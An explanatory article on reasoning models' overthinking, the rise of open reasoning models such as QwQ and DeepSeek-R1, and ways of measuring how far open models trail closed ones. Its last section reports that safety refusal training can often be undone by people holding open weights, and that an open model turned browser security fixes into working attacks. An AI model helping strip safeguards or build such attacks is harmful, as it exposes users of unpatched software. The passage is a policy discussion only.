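Later reasoning models also overthink, though to widely varying degrees. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre rod, and on hard reasoning problems. On the simple questions, the large Qwen3 model used an average of 1,632 thinking tokens, compared with 235 for OpenAI's o3 and 154 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. All three answered at least 97% correctly. A model can therefore think briefly on easy questions and still be strong at reasoning, although no model did well enough on both halves of the test for the researchers to call its thinking optimal.

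Measurements from 2026 still show many surplus tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that in five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of tokens came after the model had settled on its final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that in six open models, 41% to 74% came after measured accuracy peaked. The second range may be somewhat too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements can be the highest by chance. The newest of those six models date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading closed models of late 2026.

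Underthinking persists too, but later work suggests that it is often less damaging than Wang and colleagues feared. According to *ARBOR* (2026), a model that drops an unfinished line of reasoning usually still reaches the answer, by returning to that line or finding another, so the main effect is that it uses more tokens. Abandoning a complete correct solution is more serious, because the model rarely goes back to it. Between a sixth and a third of the failed attempts contained such a solution. *SteadyThought* (2026) proposes training models to avoid only unhelpful switches between lines of reasoning, whereas a blanket penalty on words like "alternatively" also discourages useful ones.

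The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that researchers now commonly describe the relation between reasoning length and accuracy as an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with longer reasoning up to a point and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites evidence that the best length is shorter for more capable models.

*Exstill* (2026) describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers control this trade-off by choosing how much effort a model puts into thinking. At medium effort, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 matched Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software engineering test while using 76% fewer output tokens.

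## The spread of open reasoning models and the gap with closed ones

Less than eight weeks after QwQ-32B-Preview came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a stronger reasoning model that anyone could download, and explained how it had trained it. The main releases of this period were:

| Date | Model | Access | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | Closed | The first public demonstration, with the raw reasoning hidden |
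| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek's website only | Reasoning that users could read |
| 27 November 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Open weights | A downloadable model with some scores near o1-preview's |
| 5 December 2024 | o1 | Closed | The full model that o1-preview had previewed |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Open weights | A published training method |
| 5 March 2025 | QwQ-32B | Open weights | Scores near R1's in a much smaller model |
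| Late April 2025 | Qwen3 | Open weights | Thinking that users could switch on or off |

### Why R1 was easier to reproduce

Unlike Qwen, DeepSeek published a paper on its training method along with the weights, and the method turned out to be fairly simple. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program rewards the ones with the correct final result. Training then makes answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its weight in training, called the advantage, is

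Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems of suitable difficulty with answers that a program can check, but not worked solutions written by people.

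DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. According to *Compact Reasoning*, this produced strong reasoning that was hard to read, so for R1 the company first trained the model on examples of long chains of thought. DeepSeek's paper also reported that process reward models, one of the research areas Qwen had listed in November, brought too little benefit to justify the extra resources they required in large-scale training. DeepSeek did not release its training data or code, so R1 was not fully open source either, but other developers now had a training method to try.

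Qwen's QwQ-32B used the same kind of reward. According to *Compact Reasoning*, the first stage of reinforcement learning rewarded correct mathematics answers and programs that passed tests, and the second trained the model to follow instructions, use tools and match human preferences. Qwen claimed performance comparable to R1's with about a twentieth of the parameters. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 79.5% and R1 79.8%, compared with 50.0% for the preview.

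It is less clear whether Qwen trained the successor on examples before the reinforcement learning. *Compact Reasoning* reports that Qwen skipped this step, but Qwen's model card lists supervised fine-tuning, a form of such training, alongside reinforcement learning. The card is the better evidence, though it doesn't give the order. Qwen also advises users there to sample rather than use greedy decoding, to avoid endless repetition, so it had not fully fixed one of the preview's faults.

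By the end of 2025, open reasoning models were no longer unusual. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-120b, in August. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged the most capable Chinese model so far. CAISI also noted that more and more Chinese companies were developing models at the open-weight frontier.

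### Training other models on QwQ's reasoning

Other developers trained new models on QwQ's visible reasoning, a method called distillation. In a January 2025 case described in *Sky-T1*, NovaSky gave QwQ problems with known solutions, checked its mathematics against those solutions, ran its programs against tests, and discarded the wrong answers. NovaSky also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite QwQ's text in a consistent format.

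QwQ scored about 25% on one set of coding problems when NovaSky looked for a program only in the last code block of each response, and over 90% after the responses were reformatted. This supports the suspicion that misplaced code, rather than bad code, lowered some users' LiveCodeBench results.

NovaSky ended up with about 17,000 examples, mostly in mathematics and coding, and used them to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The run took 19 hours on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $450 to rent. That price leaves out the computing needed to generate and rewrite the examples, any earlier experiments, and the development of the Qwen models on which everything rested. NovaSky's *Sky-T1-32B-Preview* (2025) gives these results, in per cent:

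| Test | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Sky-T1 | QwQ | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 85.4 | 81.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 40.8 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 54.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 9.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 75.2 |

Qwen had built QwQ from the same starting model, so the table shows how much of the gain from Qwen's undisclosed work NovaSky reproduced using only QwQ's outputs. On AIME, the starting model solved 5 of the 30 problems, Sky-T1 solved 13 and QwQ solved 15. NovaSky's claim that Sky-T1 was on par with o1-preview in mathematics and coding is fair on these figures, but Sky-T1 trailed o1-preview by 18 points on GPQA Diamond.

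Distillation worked less well on smaller models. NovaSky's early models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves. Distillation also needs a capable teacher model. R1's published method mattered more because it showed developers how to train one themselves.

### What the eleven weeks measure

QwQ came out 76 days after o1-preview, or 77 going by the 28 November release date listed on OpenRouter, a service that routes users' requests to companies hosting models. The Decoder wrote that the arrival of two Chinese reasoning models within weeks of o1 raised questions about OpenAI's competitive edge, but cautioned that o1's full capabilities were undisclosed and that OpenAI might still have a distinct advantage.

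When OpenAI announced o1-preview in September, it also published scores for the full o1, which it had not yet released. The full o1 solved 74.4% of the AIME problems in a single attempt. QwQ therefore scored close to o1-preview but far below the full o1. R1 passed 74.4% in January, 130 days after OpenAI published that score and 46 days after OpenAI released the full o1.

Counting from public releases causes the same problem with OpenAI's next model, o3. Epoch AI (2026) gives o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024 but a release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Measures based on public releases leave out a closed model during such an interval.

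The 76-day figure also rests on a few tests in mathematics and coding. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, charts a broader index of model performance, on which the gap between open and closed models peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, just after QwQ's release. The open model at that peak was DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model. The chart shows only open models that beat all earlier ones, so QwQ either scored below V3 or was missing from the data. The 76 days are a good measure of how quickly another developer could produce o1-style reasoning, but not of how far behind open models were overall.

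### How to define the lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a definition that is easy to state. Take an open model whose weights came out on day t₀ with score s on some index, and find the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least s:

lag at release = t₀ − (first day a closed model scored s or more)

The lag then grows by one day every day until a better open model appears. If a new leading open model comes out every d days and each is L days behind at release, the average lag over time is L + d/2. One estimate can therefore be weeks longer than another just because it includes the wait between releases.

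The measured gap also depends on which model the comparison starts from. Earlier in November 2024, TIME reported on a study by Epoch AI that put the best open models about a year behind. One of its examples was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 16 months to match the original GPT-4. Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind at release. Epoch started from an old closed model and measured how long an open one took to match it, whereas Raschka started from the open model and looked back to the first closed one with the same score. Counting back 71 days from Llama 3.1 405B's release gives the date of GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Raschka's chart starts that month, so it may also leave out an earlier closed model that had reached the score.

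Raschka gives a lag of 130 days for R1, which dates back to the day OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 therefore scored no higher on this broad index than a closed model from that day, although its AIME score was far above o1-preview's. An estimate based on AIME alone would have understated R1's lag, as it did QwQ's.

### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI later measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as trailing closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The 2024 study predates this index, so the drop from a year to three months is partly due to a change of method.

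Estimates also differ widely for a single model. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models:

| Source and type of test | Closed model with similar results | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
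| AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The AISI rows come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The CAISI rows and Z.ai's own claim come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

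Much of the variation in estimates of the gap comes from the choice of tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, only about four points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. A test can't show a large gap between the leading models when they all score above 90%. SemiAnalysis deals with this by dividing the history of open models into eras and using benchmarks that mattered in each.

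Developers can also tune their models to public tests, or train on the questions by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, puts open models 8 to 10 months behind closed ones on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. That difference is consistent with the suspicion that public scores overstate open models' abilities, but it could also arise because private tests may measure different skills, such as handling long practical tasks.

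DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, is an even starker case. DeepSeek's own figures put it about two months behind, while CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and combined them with a statistical model borrowed from school testing. Each AI model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

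The calculation finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, a 14-fold difference in odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task 90% of the time, V4 Pro would be expected to solve it about 39% of the time. CAISI compares American with Chinese models rather than closed with open ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed.

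A lag in months is also a poor measure of the difference in ability unless one knows how fast the leaders are improving. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was at least four months behind and probably six. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), he called this fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now." The cybersecurity results support this. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did so in none, although Raschka's general index put it only 95 days behind.

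### The gap in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, the leading open model in Raschka's comparison was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its score of 337 matched the level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

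The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in October, trails closed models by six to seven months. Current evidence suggests that open models are about three months behind on a broad public index and six or seven on harder specialised tests. Counting closed developers' unreleased models would increase both figures.

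Alibaba no longer releases the weights of its strongest model. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported on 16 November that Qwen4-Max was not open-weight, though the company promised smaller versions soon. Alibaba had kept its largest models closed before, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, contrasts this release with earlier Qwen flagships. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's service. The exception was Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, released in August 2026, which 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes as the first Max-class model with open weights.

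Qwen released that model under a custom licence, instead of the Apache 2.0 licence it used for QwQ. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, about 74 times as many as QwQ. Even at four bits per parameter, it would take up about 1,200 GB of memory, far more than any laptop has. Smaller Qwen models are still available, and Willison was running one with 27 billion parameters on a laptop in November 2026.

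Stan cites a coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which the closed model Qwen4-Max scored lower than the open model Kimi K3.1, 48.5 to 67.2.

### What open release changes for oversight

According to OpenRouter's page for QwQ-32B-Preview, no provider has served the model there since 23 October 2025. People who kept its files can still run and share them.

According to AISI's study, a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies on other people's machines, so a mistake in an open release is permanent. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after release, but people with the weights can often undo it easily.

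The same permanence has benefits. AISI notes that users can keep their data private and build on a model that no provider can change or retire. Researchers can also do safety work that requires access to the weights. The experiments that reduced QwQ's overthinking and underthinking needed this access.

How much the loss of control matters depends on what a model can do. QwQ-32B-Preview's main strength was solving contest problems. But Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 per attack, before users received the updates. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed systems, before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. In July, it estimated this lag at four to seven months for cybersecurity.
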